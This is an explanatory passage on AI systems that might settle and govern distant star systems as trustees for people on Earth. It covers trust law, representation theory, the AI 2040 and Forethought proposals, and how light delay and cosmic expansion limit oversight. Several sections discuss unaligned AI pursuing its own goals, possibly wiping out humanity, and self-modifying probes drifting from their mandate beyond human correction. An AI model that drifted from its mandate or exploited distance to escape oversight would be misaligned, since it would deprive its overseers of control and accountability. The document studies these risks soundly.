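# AI trustees for distant space: whether machines could settle and govern it on behalf of people who stay near Earth

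## What would it mean for AI systems to hold distant space in trust?

An AI trustee for distant space is an AI system that would settle other star systems and run them for the benefit of people who stay on or near Earth. No such system exists, nor does a spacecraft that could carry one. The idea draws on two bodies of work. Engineers who study interstellar probes have assumed since the 1970s that the probes would have to run themselves. More recently, researchers who study the long-term future of advanced AI have begun to ask who should own or govern the places these probes reach.

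Suppose people on Earth send a probe to a star 100 light-years away, with an AI system in charge and no humans aboard. The flight takes more than a century even at close to the speed of light, and a thousand years at a tenth of the speed of light. On arrival, the AI system mines asteroids, builds factories and power stations from the material, and eventually controls the resources of the whole star system. Its written terms require it to use all of this for people on Earth, none of whom will ever go there. Its report that the first factory works takes 100 years to reach Earth, and a reply takes another 100 years, by which time the people who wrote the terms are very likely long dead.

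The engineering is speculative, but there is published research on it. Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, sort AI probes into four types by what they do at their destination. An Explorer carries out a science programme its designers fixed before launch. A Philosopher devises its own programme, an Ambassador handles contact with extraterrestrials, and a Founder uses local resources on a large scale, enough to build a habitat for humans or perhaps to alter conditions across a planet. The probe in the 100-light-year case is a Founder without the human colonists. Hein and Baxter estimate that a spacecraft with roughly the computing power of a human brain would weigh dozens to hundreds of tons in the 2050s, if computers kept improving at their 2018 rate. They are more cautious about the factories, because a machine that copies itself from raw ore needs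 something close to a whole industrial base and must adapt its mining and manufacturing to whatever the star system contains.

Machines would probably go first because they are cheaper to send and harder to destroy. Robert Bradbury, a theorist of machine intelligence quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Future AI* (2019), held that only AI systems or uploaded human minds could carry enough redundancy to survive the hazards of space while using little matter and energy. In many of the older designs, machines go ahead to prepare for people. *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization* (2016), for example, describes probes that build colonies before human colonists arrive, whereas under a trust no colonists would follow the machines.

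### The parts of a trust

A trust is a legal arrangement in which one party manages property for another. HCCH's *Note on the application and interpretation of Article 2* (2026), a guide from the intergovernmental body that drafts treaties on cross-border private law, traces trusts to England around the twelfth century. Knights needed someone to look after their property while they fought abroad, and orders of friars needed someone to hold property for them because church law forbade them to own any.

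The *Recognition of Trusts Act 1987* sets out the text of the Hague Trusts Convention of 1985 as part of United Kingdom law. Under Article 2 of the Convention, a trust arises when its founder gives control of assets to a trustee, who must use them for a beneficiary or for a purpose the founder has named. The assets form a separate fund, outside the trustee's own estate. Title to them is in the trustee's name, or in someone else's name on the trustee's behalf. The trustee has the power and the duty to manage the assets under the terms of the trust, and is accountable for doing so.

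In common-law countries such as England, trusts usually also split ownership. The trustee legally owns the property, while the beneficiary holds an equitable interest, a right to enjoy the property or profit from it. HCCH stresses that this interest is a form of ownership and more than a claim against the trustee. If a trustee sells a house, the trustee must give the proceeds to the beneficiary or use them for the beneficiary in some other way that the terms allow. On that model, a person on Earth would own part of what a remote machine controlled, rather than depend on the machine's charity.

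Lawyers call the person who creates a trust the settlor. "Founder" is clearer in a report about space, where "settlor" is easily confused with "settler". "Founder" here is unrelated to Hein and Baxter's Founder probes.

| Part of the trust | Role | In the 100-light-year case |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | Hands over the assets and sets the terms | The people, companies or governments that launch the probe |
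| Trustee | Controls the assets and manages them for others | The AI system that runs the probe and later the industry at the star |
| Beneficiary | Has the right to benefit | People on or near Earth, most of them born after the launch |
| Trust fund | The assets, kept apart from the trustee's own | The probe, then the materials, energy and factories at the star |
| Mandate | The written terms: what the trustee must do, may do and must not do | Terms that the founders fix at launch, with or without a way to amend them |

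The analogy with an ordinary trust is imperfect. The founder of an ordinary trust hands over something he owns. The people who launch the probe own the probe but not the star, and nearly everything in the eventual fund is matter that nobody held until the trustee took possession of it. So the founders cannot give the star to the beneficiaries. They can only instruct a machine to claim it on the beneficiaries' behalf, and whether they have any right to do so is a separate question from whether the machine obeys.

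The geography is also the reverse of the medieval case. A knight went abroad while his land and his trustee stayed in England, within reach of the king. HCCH notes that beneficiaries who disagreed with a trustee's decisions could at first only petition the monarch, and later the Lord Chancellor. In the 100-light-year case, the beneficiaries stay at home near the courts and the trustee is away with the property, so a court order from Earth would take a century to reach the trustee.

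Article 2 of the convention allows a trust's founder to keep certain rights and powers, and it allows a trustee to be one of the beneficiaries. A mandate could therefore still create a trust if it let people on Earth amend its terms, or if it set aside a share of the star's resources for the AI system itself, supposing the system had interests of its own. It is unclear whether any court would accept a machine as a trustee, since Article 11 presupposes someone who can sue and defend a lawsuit. The term "AI trustee" describes the role of an AI system that controls resources and must use them for the benefit of others, with discretion over how.

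### Agents, delegates and trustees

Economists and political scientists describe this kind of relationship more generally as one between a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out. It is difficult because the agent may know things the principal does not and may have different goals. Both problems are serious in the 100-light-year case. The AI system sees the star as it is, while people on Earth see it as it was a century ago and cannot watch the system directly to check what goals it is pursuing.

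Computer scientists use "agent" in another sense. Hein and Baxter borrow a definition of an agent as a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them over time "in pursuit of its own agenda". A probe must be this kind of agent to cope with an unfamiliar star system. For a trust to work, the probe's own agenda must be to benefit other people.

A trust has a beneficiary as well as a principal and an agent. The founders delegate the task, but the people meant to benefit from it live on Earth centuries later. These beneficiaries become principals only if the mandate gives them some power to instruct the trustee.

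Political theorists have long disputed how far an agent should follow instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* distinguishes a delegate, who follows the expressed preferences of the people he represents, from a trustee, who follows his own understanding of the best course. Edmund Burke gave the classic defence of the trustee in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* of November 1774, after a colleague had spoken in favour of binding instructions from the voters. Burke replied that a representative owes his constituents his judgment as well as his industry, and that he betrays them if he sacrifices that judgment to their opinion. He also argued that government is a matter of reason, and that it made no sense for the people who settle a question to be "perhaps three hundred miles distant from those who hear the arguments".

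The star in the example is about two trillion times farther off than that, and Burke's reasoning gives some support to letting the AI system decide, since it knows the local facts far better than people on Earth do. But a good decision also depends on what people on Earth want and how they live, and the AI system's news of that is a century old. Burke's constituents could also follow what he did in Parliament and vote against him at the next election. Hanna Pitkin's 1967 book *The Concept of Representation* still frames the subject. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of her view, the representative must be free to act on his own judgment, and the represented must keep the capacity to authorise him and hold him to account. Distance makes these conditions harder to reconcile, because it strengthens the case for the trustee's freedom while making the trustee harder for constituents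 to control.

An AI trustee's mandate is the standing terms under which it acts, so even a trustee with very wide discretion has one. This is broader than Burke's use of "mandates" for orders that a member of Parliament would have to obey blindly. The founders might write the mandate in such detail that the AI system became, in effect, a delegate following their orders after their deaths, or they might write little more than an instruction to do good for those on Earth. Most of the design problem lies between those extremes.

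### What the arrangement excludes and what it assumes

A trust is easy to confuse with three similar arrangements. The first is a remote-controlled tool, which waits for orders from Earth whenever it meets something new, as a Mars rover does at an unexpected obstacle. Hein and Baxter rule this out even for Alpha Centauri, little more than four light-years away. The second is an independent successor, an AI system that owns what it settles and owes people on Earth nothing. In the third, humans travel themselves, as passengers, frozen embryos or digital copies of their minds, so the people with a stake in the new place are there to look after it.

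The AI system's role varies among published schemes. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (Forethought, 2026), for instance, describes a scheme in which an AI system on each probe would enforce a few universal rules and otherwise leave the colony to govern itself. The research group takes this idea from a supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario written as a policy recommendation.

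Such schemes rest on the large assumption that the machine would be aligned, meaning that it would reliably pursue the goals its designers or principals intended. Forethought's proposal also assumes a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The probe in the 100-light-year case might manage with less, but any system able to build an industrial economy unaided would be powerful enough that its goals mattered a great deal.

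The question of trusteeship mostly arises if alignment succeeds. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, an essay by an alignment researcher, considers what people should do with AI if they can align it. Others think success is so doubtful that the discussion is a distraction. The essay *on owning galaxies* scorns plans to divide galaxies fairly among humans, arguing that many of the goals a superintelligence might have would lead it to wipe out humanity.

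This objection may well be right about priorities. If alignment fails badly, the outcome is an independent successor, possibly with no humans left on Earth to be beneficiaries, and the terms of a trust become irrelevant. But the objection does not address what to do if alignment succeeds, when a launch decision might come quickly and be hard to reverse.

Alignment could also succeed at first and fail later. Hein and Baxter discuss probes that rewrite their own software to suit what they find. They list as an open problem how to be sure that a system able to change its own utility function, the formal measure of what it is trying to achieve, would not take harmful actions. A probe that flies for centuries and then runs a star system for thousands of years has many opportunities to change, so an AI trustee needs more than good behaviour at launch. Forethought would probably oppose its own scheme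 without strong guarantees that the machine would enforce only its narrow code.

Even with that property granted, three difficulties remain: oversight, participation and legitimacy.

A trustee has to be accountable, so somebody must be able to find out what it did and act on the discovery. Forethought argues that punishment after the fact cannot work across great distances and that enforcement must be local. Its leading example is about galaxies, where news of a violation might take millions of years to arrive. At 100 light-years, it would take two centuries for news to arrive and a response to return. That is longer than anyone now lives, but some institutions last that long. The argument is therefore weaker at this distance, though how much weaker depends on what can go wrong in 200 years.

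Participation is harder to measure. Pitkin's simplest definition of representing is to "make present again", and in that sense an AI trustee might make the people of Earth present at a star they will never visit. It is not obvious that this counts as taking part in settling it. Someone can live on the income from a family trust without making any decisions about how it is run. People who value settling space for the wealth it yields may be content with such a position, but those who want to explore, decide or build could miss out on that even with an excellent trustee.

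The founders need legitimacy as much as the machine does. They would write the mandate, choose the beneficiaries and send the probe, committing a whole star system in the name of people who had no say. Even if the beneficiaries did well, the founders might have lacked the authority to act. Forethought concedes that its nightwatchmen would lock in a set of rules, and that a bad set might close off moral and social progress. The founders could ask everyone alive for consent before the launch, but most of the beneficiaries would not yet have been born.

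## Who has proposed such arrangements, and how do they differ?

Few writers propose a full trusteeship. Most published schemes cover only part of one, either the machines that would settle space or the terms on which people would own the result.

The engineering designs give people on Earth no stake. For example, the classic use of Hein and Baxter's Founder probe, according to Centauri Dreams, is as a seedship, which would carry human embryos instead of adults to save mass and energy. The beneficiaries are the colonists who grow up at the destination. Robert Freitas's REPRO, a fusion-powered probe, would use local material to build a copy of itself every 500 years. If every copy did the same and travel took no time, there would be more than a thousand probes after 5,000 years. A trustee that copied itself this way would have to pass its mandate on to each copy unchanged.

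### Claims to space in AI 2040

The most detailed scheme for ownership comes from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, in which the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote part of the scenario, describes what happens next in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Once people are very certain that their AI systems are fully aligned, they hand them the "sovereignty layer" of government, which includes the final say over nuclear weapons. Presidents and party leaders still run everyday policy, but an AI system would refuse a pointless order to launch the missiles. Superintelligent systems then help plan humanity's expansion into space, in consultation with human governments.

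The plans for space are in an epilogue and a space governance supplement. Alexander says the team kept them out of the main text because it feared policymakers in Washington would balk at a discussion of which type of auction should allocate galaxies. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* describes some of the terms and objects to several of them. By its account, everyone would receive a claim to resources in space and could sell it for assets on Earth. One plan in the epilogue would give 10% of resources to people who had behaved altruistically.

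A set of Universal Rights would limit what owners could do with their claims. Commenters on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the forum post that announced the scenario, mention bans on slavery and torture. According to a passage one of them quotes from the supplement, working out the exact bounds might take "non-trivial reflection by advanced ASI" (artificial superintelligence), in which case the machines would help write the rules they follow.

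The critic thinks the supplement gives a good reason for settling the division of space early. If people expect bargaining power to decide it, they will spend the period of fastest AI progress competing for position when they should be cooperating to reduce the risks. Equal claims would remove that incentive. The critic thinks that letting people sell their claims freely would bring it back, because whoever was richest when AI arrived could buy up other people's galaxies.

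Whether people would sell their claims is uncertain. The critic points to the privatisation of Russian state companies after the Soviet collapse, when ordinary citizens received shares and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few people gained control within a decade. A commenter on the forum post expects the opposite. Each person would own about one ten-billionth of everything humans could reach. The commenter doubts there is enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority, even if most owners cared only mildly about their claims.

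The Russian case is a weaker guide than it looks because many of those sellers needed the money, whereas Alexander reports that each citizen in Plan A receives a dividend of $1.6 million a year by 2035, adjusted for falling prices. But even rich people might sell a distant galaxy cheaply, since it would yield nothing to an owner on Earth for millions of years. A claim to a nearby star might be harder to buy because it could yield something within a few generations.

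The supplement suggests a waiting period before anyone could sell, though according to the critic it treats even that as somewhat paternalistic. The critic would ban sales outright, along with indirect transfers such as loans against a claim or thousand-year leases. Legal precedents include the rule that Americans cannot sign away their Social Security benefits and the spendthrift clause, which stops a trust's beneficiary from giving up future payments. The spendthrift trust is closest to the idea of an AI trustee, because the beneficiary receives the income while someone else keeps and manages the property.

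Such a ban would block some trades that both sides wanted. The critic doubts that it would leave resources idle, because nearly everyone could find some use for a share, even if only by having it mined and the output sent to Earth. This is close to a trust, because the owner never leaves Earth and a machine would have to do the mining and decide what was worth sending. Over interstellar distances, the machine would more likely send information than metal, which is very expensive to move.

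### Releasing space in stages

Founders could also leave most of space unallocated. According to the critic, the supplement discusses releasing a tenth of all resources at once, another tenth after a hundred years, another after a thousand, and the rest in later stages. If each date were ten times as far off as the one before, the last tenth would become available in ten billion years. Even if the later gaps were much shorter, people alive at the launch would control only a small part of what their machines could eventually reach.

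In the critic's own version, people would first allocate everything within 1,000 light-years, and a future competition or civic process would assign each further shell of 1,000 light-years. The disc of our galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so the first round would cover well under 1% of it. No probe can reach the second shell in less than 1,000 years, which leaves a long time to decide who should have it.

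Either version would let people correct mistakes between rounds, whereas a single allocation is final. But both would reward people for preparing to win the next round. Early owners could use their resources to enhance their abilities, and the critic accepts that later contests would need some adjustment to stay fair. A commenter on the essay points out that people could clone themselves, or raise many loyal offspring, to collect more shares. The critic would count a person's clones as one claimant and treat the forcible alignment of offspring as a possible breach of the Universal Rights. The clone rule seems workable, but the offspring rule would be hard to apply because ordinary parents also try to pass on their loyalties.

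Forethought quotes the supplement's suggestion that every probe might carry a nightwatchman to stop colonies from seizing resources that belong to others. Under staged release, the nightwatchman would also guard space that nobody yet owned, protecting it for future owners who had not yet been chosen, many of them not yet born. This is the part of AI 2040 that most resembles a trust, although the machine would only keep the property safe, not develop it for anyone.

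### How much the machines would decide

The scenario's discussion of claims and auctions may exaggerate how much humans would decide. One of the scenario's authors, replying to a comment on *AI 2040 Plan A*, wrote that the AI systems might be philosophically competent enough to solve nearly all the remaining problems. The author thought people should mostly be handing such questions over to them by then. The team wrote specific rules to show what the solutions might look like. On this reading, *AI 2040* recommends a trustee with very wide discretion, and the property scheme is an example of what the trustee might choose.

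That relies heavily on the machines' judgment. The same author agreed that AI systems with such philosophical competence could be very hard to build and might not arise by default, and wished the team had thought about this more carefully.

Alexander leaves open how far AI systems should follow government orders, follow the general will of humanity or search for moral truth on their own. A system that followed orders would be a delegate, while one that searched for moral truth on its own would be a trustee with almost no mandate. He expects each country either to give its AI systems its own values or to leave the choice to companies and individuals, and the systems then to bargain over any conflicts. He also expects humans to find the bargaining incomprehensible, so people on Earth might have trouble checking whether their own system had bargained well.

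Some commenters on the forum post preferred an older idea, coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI system would act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. This would let a remote trustee try to work out Earth's considered wishes without waiting centuries for instructions. But a person who had reflected for a thousand years might want things that seem alien to the person alive today. One commenter therefore suggested asking what a person's future selves would do if they were trying to help the present one, and acting only where many simulations agreed.

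The same commenter gave a practical reason for AI 2040's simpler scheme: a fairly intelligent reader can grasp it in a paragraph and see why it might be fair. This matters for a mandate that needs public consent, because a promise that everyone will get a share is easier to understand, and to hold someone to, than a promise that a machine will work out what everyone would have wanted.

Forethought mentions a more extreme arrangement, in which an immensely wise sovereign AI would make every important decision in each star system. It objects that this could mean giving up freedom altogether.

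### Gaining power first and deciding later

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, offers a reason to let machines gather resources before people know how they want to use them. His argument concerns power in general and depends on what he calls the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from a proof about board games such as Hex, in which an extra piece never hurts its owner. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy as if playing second. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists.

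Christiano applies this loosely to a contest between humans and an unaligned AI system, one with goals that humans do not share. Whatever its goals, the system must first acquire influence, for example by gaining energy, computing power and security, which are useful for almost any purpose. Humans may not know what they will eventually want, but their own aligned AI systems can acquire the same things. Christiano calls this influence "flexible" because its holders can decide later how to use it. If the aligned systems are equally capable, they can copy whatever strategy the unaligned system finds.

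In Christiano's example, humans control 99% of all resources and an unaligned system controls 1%. The humans split into 99 coalitions with 1% each, and every coalition copies the unaligned system's strategy. All 100 players then have equal resources and prospects, so each can expect to finish with 1% of the total, and the humans together with 99%. The humans might do better by cooperating, perhaps to shut the unaligned system down. The 99% is an average over possible outcomes, so in a contest with only one winner it would mean a 99% chance that humans control everything and a 1% chance that they control nothing.

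For distant space, the argument suggests a mandate that specifies very little about final goals. The founders would tell the trustee to claim and develop as much as any rival could, keep what it acquires usable for many purposes, and leave the large choices to people. Christiano gives a comparable instruction from business. Instead of telling the AI system to start a car company, the user asks it to make money and keep him in control of the company and its profits.

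The second part of that instruction is harder. Christiano accepts that the user may be unable to tell whether he is in control, so the AI system must go by what the user would count as control after careful thought. If the trustee were 100 light-years away, people on Earth would depend almost entirely on its understanding of what it meant for them to be in control.

People can also lose influence through their own choices, even if their AI systems work perfectly. Many care less about the distant future than about their own lifetimes, and will spend resources that a more patient rival would invest. Christiano also worries that some people will give resources to an unaligned system because it seems a good idea at the time. A free market in claims to galaxies would make both mistakes easier, since a patient buyer could buy the claims of everyone who preferred money now. This supports the critic's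 ban on sales, apart from any concern about inequality.

### Whether good values can keep up

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a further objection in *Can Goodness Compete?*, warning that values which seek only growth may outcompete all others. In an invented example, one fleet of probes reinvests everything it produces and doubles in size every century. A trustee's fleet starts at the same size but sends a tenth of its output to Earth, so it grows at nine-tenths of the rate. If both always have room to expand, the first fleet is twice as large after 1,000 years and about a thousand times as large after 10,000.

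Strategy-stealing suggests that the trustee could also reinvest everything and provide for its beneficiaries once the expansion was over. People alive at the launch would get nothing from that. But the trustee may not need to wait, because a tenth is far more than Earth requires. Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so a trustee with a whole star could provide for everyone on Earth with a trivial share of what it could produce. A rival that spent nothing on anyone would grow only slightly faster than a trustee that did this.

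This reply works less well for values that restrict the methods of growth. If the founders forbid the trustee to take a neighbour's star, or to get work done by creating minds that suffer, the trustee cannot wait until the race is over to obey, because a rival would win by breaking the rule. Carlsmith's objection is therefore more serious for a trustee with strict moral limits than for one that only has to support people on Earth.

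Rules that bind everyone could remove the disadvantage. Forethought fears that a free-for-all would favour "locust" values, its term for value systems aimed only at acquiring and consuming resources. It would have nightwatchmen stop probes that broke agreed limits on racing. AI 2040's claims might have a similar effect, provided that someone enforced them. Also, if a settled star is easier to defend than to conquer, fast-growing rivals could take unclaimed space but not what others already held.

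### The case for a trust, and its rivals

The case for trusteeship rests on the fact that very few humans could make the journey. If only those who reached distant space had a right to it, nearly all of it would go to machines or to people who had become digital. With an AI trustee, someone could remain a biological human on Earth and still have a share in a distant star and some say over its use. This would matter especially to people who doubt that a digital copy of their mind would be them, since they would otherwise have to choose between a stake in space and what they regard as their own survival.

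A trust could also serve people who disagree about what space is for, since it would let them secure the resources while they continue to disagree. It depends on alignment as heavily as any other scheme that relies on AI to serve people. *on owning galaxies* attributes the belief that human property rights will survive superintelligence to a lack of imagination. This criticism would apply to trusts too, because a beneficiary's share is a property right.

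Leaving distant space unsettled for now would require less of the machines. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying decisions about space governance to keep options open, and making any new global arrangements explicitly temporary. A few centuries of delay would sacrifice little, because the stars will last far longer. But the delay would protect everyone only if no one broke it. *How to Make the Future Better* also warns that one country or company could grab unowned resources within the solar system, perhaps gaining a billionfold increase in energy, and turn a temporary lead in technology into permanent superiority. A pause on interstellar probes would not prevent that.

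A more radical alternative is to let AI systems own what they settle. The physicist Frank Tipler forecast something close to this at a colloquium in July 2025. *Video Terasem Colloquium July 20* reports that he expects artificial general intelligence to decide how to colonise the universe and whether to take biological humans along. He also said the machines would eventually control the whole universe.

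There are better reasons to favour AI ownership. If the machines have interests of their own, a trust that makes them work for thousands of years for people who never visit looks a lot like forced labour. Ownership might also make humans safer. Without a legal relationship, humans and AI systems may each have reason to disable the other first. If AI systems had rights to hold property, make contracts and sue, both sides could profit from trade, and each would lose something by attacking.

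The safety argument is much weaker between stars than on Earth. It relies on many small trades, in which each side can stop dealing with a partner who cheats. At 100 light-years, one exchange of offer and reply takes 200 years. In a more extreme case from Forethought, a man on Earth keeps his side of a bargain for two million years before he learns that his partner in the Andromeda galaxy never kept his. The argument about forced labour does not weaken with distance, though giving the AI system a share of the trust could answer it.

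| Scheme | Who benefits | Discretion of the AI system | Who enforces the terms | Who can change them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims for all (AI 2040) | Everyone at first, then whoever buys the claims | Wide, if people hand most decisions over to AI | Possibly a nightwatchman on every probe | People in later rounds, for space not yet released |
| Shares that nobody can sell (*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*) | Every holder, permanently | Enough to work a share for an absent owner | Whoever upholds the ban on sales | A later civic process, for more distant shells |
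| Nightwatchman (Forethought) | Settlers and their neighbours | Narrow, limited to a short universal code | The nightwatchman | Legitimate authorities, perhaps through a vote of everyone |
| Sovereign AI (an alternative that Forethought rejects) | Depends on the AI system's values | Almost total | The AI system | Depends on how its makers design it |
| Flexible influence (Christiano) | The people whom the aligned AI systems serve | Wide on methods, with final goals left to people | No outside enforcer, so alignment must hold | The same people, as long as they stay in control |
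| Delay (Forethought) | Later generations, who keep their options | None over distant space for now | Whoever can stop early launches | Later generations |
| AI ownership (the outcome Tipler predicts) | The AI systems | Complete | The AI systems | The AI systems |

A founder who wanted a full trusteeship could try to combine several of these ideas, using AI 2040 to name the beneficiaries, Christiano's argument to justify giving the trustee freedom over methods, and Forethought's proposal to provide an enforcer. The combination would need some compromises. Christiano's trustee has to match the fastest rival, but a nightwatchman would forbid some of the ways of doing so. Permanent claims also settle who owns a galaxy long before anyone knows what it is good for, and Christiano wants to postpone such choices. Of the AI 2040 proposals, staged release fits his approach most easily because it leaves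 most of the decisions to people who will know more.

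## How much could people on Earth know and decide at each distance?

Leaving decisions to people who will know more works only if news reaches them and their answer arrives in time to matter. The round-trip delay, for a report to reach Earth and a reply to return, is at least two years per light-year of distance. The first report takes longer because the probe has to get there before sending it. The table assumes the probe flies at a tenth of the speed of light, except to Mars.

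| Place | Distance | Round-trip delay | Launch to first report | What Earth could still usefully decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | Up to 22 light-minutes | Up to 44 minutes | 6 to 12 months | Budgets and constitutional changes, but only slow emergencies |
| Proxima Centauri | 4.25 light-years | 8.5 years | 47 years | Constitutional changes and plans for a decade or more, but not yearly budgets |
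| The star in the earlier example | 100 light-years | 200 years | 1,100 years | Constitutional changes |
| Galactic centre | About 27,000 light-years | About 54,000 years | About 300,000 years | Constitutional changes, if any institution lasts long enough to make them |
| Andromeda galaxy | About 2.5 million light-years | About 5 million years | About 27.5 million years | Little beyond permanent principles |

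In the last column, an order counts as useful if the facts behind it still hold when it arrives. Emergencies develop within minutes or days, a budget usually covers a year, and a constitution is meant to last for generations.

Even Mars is too far away for people on Earth to handle a fire or a pressure leak. The delays in the table come from *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, a NASA analysis by McBrayer, Chai and Judd. It also found that every crewed mission would lose contact for two to three weeks while the Sun interfered with radio signals. Robotic missions usually pause during these blackouts, but a crew has to carry on, and so would a trustee running an industry that people depended on. A relay spacecraft elsewhere on Earth's orbit around the Sun could maintain contact, but would add about five minutes to the delay each way.

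At Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, a yearly budget from Earth no longer makes sense, because the accounts behind it would be eight and a half years old when it arrived. If a new industry there doubled in size every year, it would have grown about 360-fold in that time.

Constitutional changes could survive a delay of two centuries. The Twenty-seventh Amendment to the US Constitution took almost 203 years from proposal to ratification, slightly longer than a signal would take to reach a star 100 light-years away and return. But that amendment only concerned the timing of congressional pay rises, and a rule about how to treat a new kind of mind might be more urgent. A signal would take 54,000 years to reach the galactic centre and return, about ten times as long as people have been writing. The round trip to the Andromeda galaxy would take about five million years, and that long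 ago our ancestors had not yet made stone tools.

Messages can still be frequent when the delay is long, but they are old when they arrive. Earth could send the distant star a new budget every January and receive its accounts every December, but each budget would respond to accounts a century old and take effect a century later. The delay limits how often one side can respond to the other.

People on Earth could also send orders during the flight. If the probe flew to the star 100 light-years away at a tenth of the speed of light, any order sent in the first 900 years would reach it before it arrived. At 99% of the speed of light, the flight would take 101 years, and only orders sent in the first year would reach the probe before it arrived. A slow probe therefore gives people on Earth far more time to correct the mandate before the trustee controls anything of value, but it also gives the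 trustee more time to change.

Less of that time would pass on board a fast probe, only about 14 years at 99% of light speed. *The Adventures of the Rocketeer* (2009), a study of constantly accelerating rockets, describes a more extreme journey across the universe, most of which takes place between about the 23rd and 26th years on the ship's clock. The trustee could arrive with fairly fresh memories of founders who had died long before. Such speeds require enormous energy, make collisions with dust more dangerous, and make stopping much harder.

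### Where cosmic expansion ends contact

Delay alone does not make communication impossible, however long it is. Andromeda and our own galaxy belong to the Local Group, about 55 galaxies that gravity holds together. People in any two of these galaxies could exchange messages for as long as both sides survived.

Beyond the Local Group, the space between groups of galaxies is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, explains the consequences using comoving distance. Cosmologists measure this distance on a grid that expands with space, so a distant galaxy stays at roughly the same place on the grid while its actual distance from us grows. The intergalactic distances in the rest of this section are comoving.

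In the long run, actual distances between groups of galaxies will double every 12 billion years. Light will then cover half as much of the grid in each 12-billion-year period as it did in the one before. The total distance it covers on the grid therefore approaches a limit, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1. Ord puts this limit at 16.5 billion light-years for a signal that leaves Earth today, so no signal or spacecraft that leaves now can reach a galaxy farther away.

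A mission that has to report back can go only half as far, about 8.2 billion light-years, even at almost the speed of light. *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel* gives a similar contrast in terms of redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light by cosmic expansion. A rocket could reach a galaxy that we see today at a redshift of 1.7, but it could go no farther than a redshift of 0.65 if it had to come home.

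These limits tighten with time. In about 150 billion years, no signal will be able to cross from the Local Group to even the nearest neighbouring group. People here could watch the early history of a settlement in a distant galaxy, but light from later events would never reach them, however good their telescopes were. As the last visible moment approached, events would seem to slow down and the light would become fainter and redder.

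### Olson's distance budget

In *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, the physicist S. Jay Olson (2022) uses this limit to measure how much a settlement could ever communicate with its home galaxy. He imagines a civilisation that spreads in all directions from one galaxy and settles every other galaxy it reaches. His measure, the degree of conversation (n), is the number of successive one-way signals the two sides can exchange, starting with the settlement's first report. If n is 1, the settlement can report but never receive an answer, and if n is 2, it can receive one answer.

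Olson treats the distance that light can still travel as a budget, Rmax, which he puts at about 16.6 billion light-years. (Ord's figure differs slightly because he uses slightly different measurements of the universe.) Everything that takes time uses up part of the budget, and the cost is the distance light could have covered meanwhile. A spacecraft that travels a distance R at a speed v, written as a fraction of the speed of light, costs R/v. Each signal between the settlement and home costs R, so n signals cost nR. The farthest settlement that can exchange n signals uses the whole budget:

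R/v + nR = Rmax

Solving for R gives the greatest distance at which n signals are possible:

R = v × Rmax / (1 + vn)

With n = 0, the distance is v × Rmax, the farthest the civilisation can ever spread. Dividing the general formula by this gives 1/(1 + vn), the radius of the region that allows n signals as a fraction of the radius of the whole civilisation. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the region's share of the final volume is:

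1/(1 + vn)³

At close to the speed of light, only 1/8 of the final volume can ever send a report home, and only 1/27 can also receive an answer. At half the speed of light, the shares are 8/27 and 1/8.

| What the settlement can do | Near light speed: farthest distance and share of volume | Half light speed: farthest distance and share of volume |
|---|---|---|
| Exist, without ever reporting home (n = 0) | 16.6 billion light-years, 100% | 8.3 billion light-years, 100% |
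| Send one report (n = 1) | 8.3 billion light-years, 12.5% | 5.5 billion light-years, about 30% |
| Report and receive an answer (n = 2) | 5.5 billion light-years, about 4% | 4.2 billion light-years, 12.5% |
| Report, receive an answer and reply to it (n = 3) | 4.2 billion light-years, about 1.6% | 3.3 billion light-years, 6.4% |

Each row includes the regions in the rows below it. At about 26% of the speed of light, reports can reach Earth from half of the final volume.

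Slow expansion is worse for oversight than it looks from the shares alone. Slower probes leave a smaller fraction of the civilisation unable to report mainly because they never reach most of the places that could not report. They also settle fewer of the places that could. Ord estimates that a signal sent now could reach about 20 billion galaxies. On that figure, probes near light speed could settle over two billion galaxies that were able to report, whereas probes at half light speed could settle only about 700 million.

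Nearby galaxies allow many more exchanges. Rearranging the budget gives n = Rmax/R − 1/v. For NGC 300, which is about 6 million light-years away and which Olson treats as the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group, he calculates about 2,770 signals at any plausible speed, or roughly 1,385 reports with an answer to each. The first report and answer would take about 12 million years, and later ones would take longer as the distance grew. For the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light-years away, he calculates only about 70 signals.

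To get his result, Olson assumes that signals travel at the speed of light and spacecraft travel more slowly. He also assumes that the civilisation's frontier advances at a constant speed relative to the expanding grid, arguing that many short hops from galaxy to galaxy would average out. Finally, he assumes that no alien civilisation blocks the way, although he thinks such collisions are possible and perhaps quite likely. Collisions would stop the expansion early, so they would tend to remove the most distant settlements, which could not have reported anyway.

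The assumption of standard cosmology matters most. In the standard model, the dark energy that accelerates the expansion of the universe keeps a constant density forever. Ord wrote in 2021 that measurements were consistent with this to within about 10% but did not yet exclude other models. If the expansion stopped accelerating, the budget would have no limit, and in principle every settlement could eventually report. If dark energy grew stronger, it could tear galaxies apart within a finite time.

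### Orders can reach places that cannot report

Olson's count starts with a report from the settlement, so it leaves out orders Earth sends earlier. The derivation below is not his, but it uses only his budget.

Suppose Earth sends an order some time after the launch, when light could already have covered a distance s. The order then has to travel R, so it arrives if:

s + R is less than Rmax

The settlement's first report can leave only after the flight, so it reaches home if:

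R/v + R is less than Rmax

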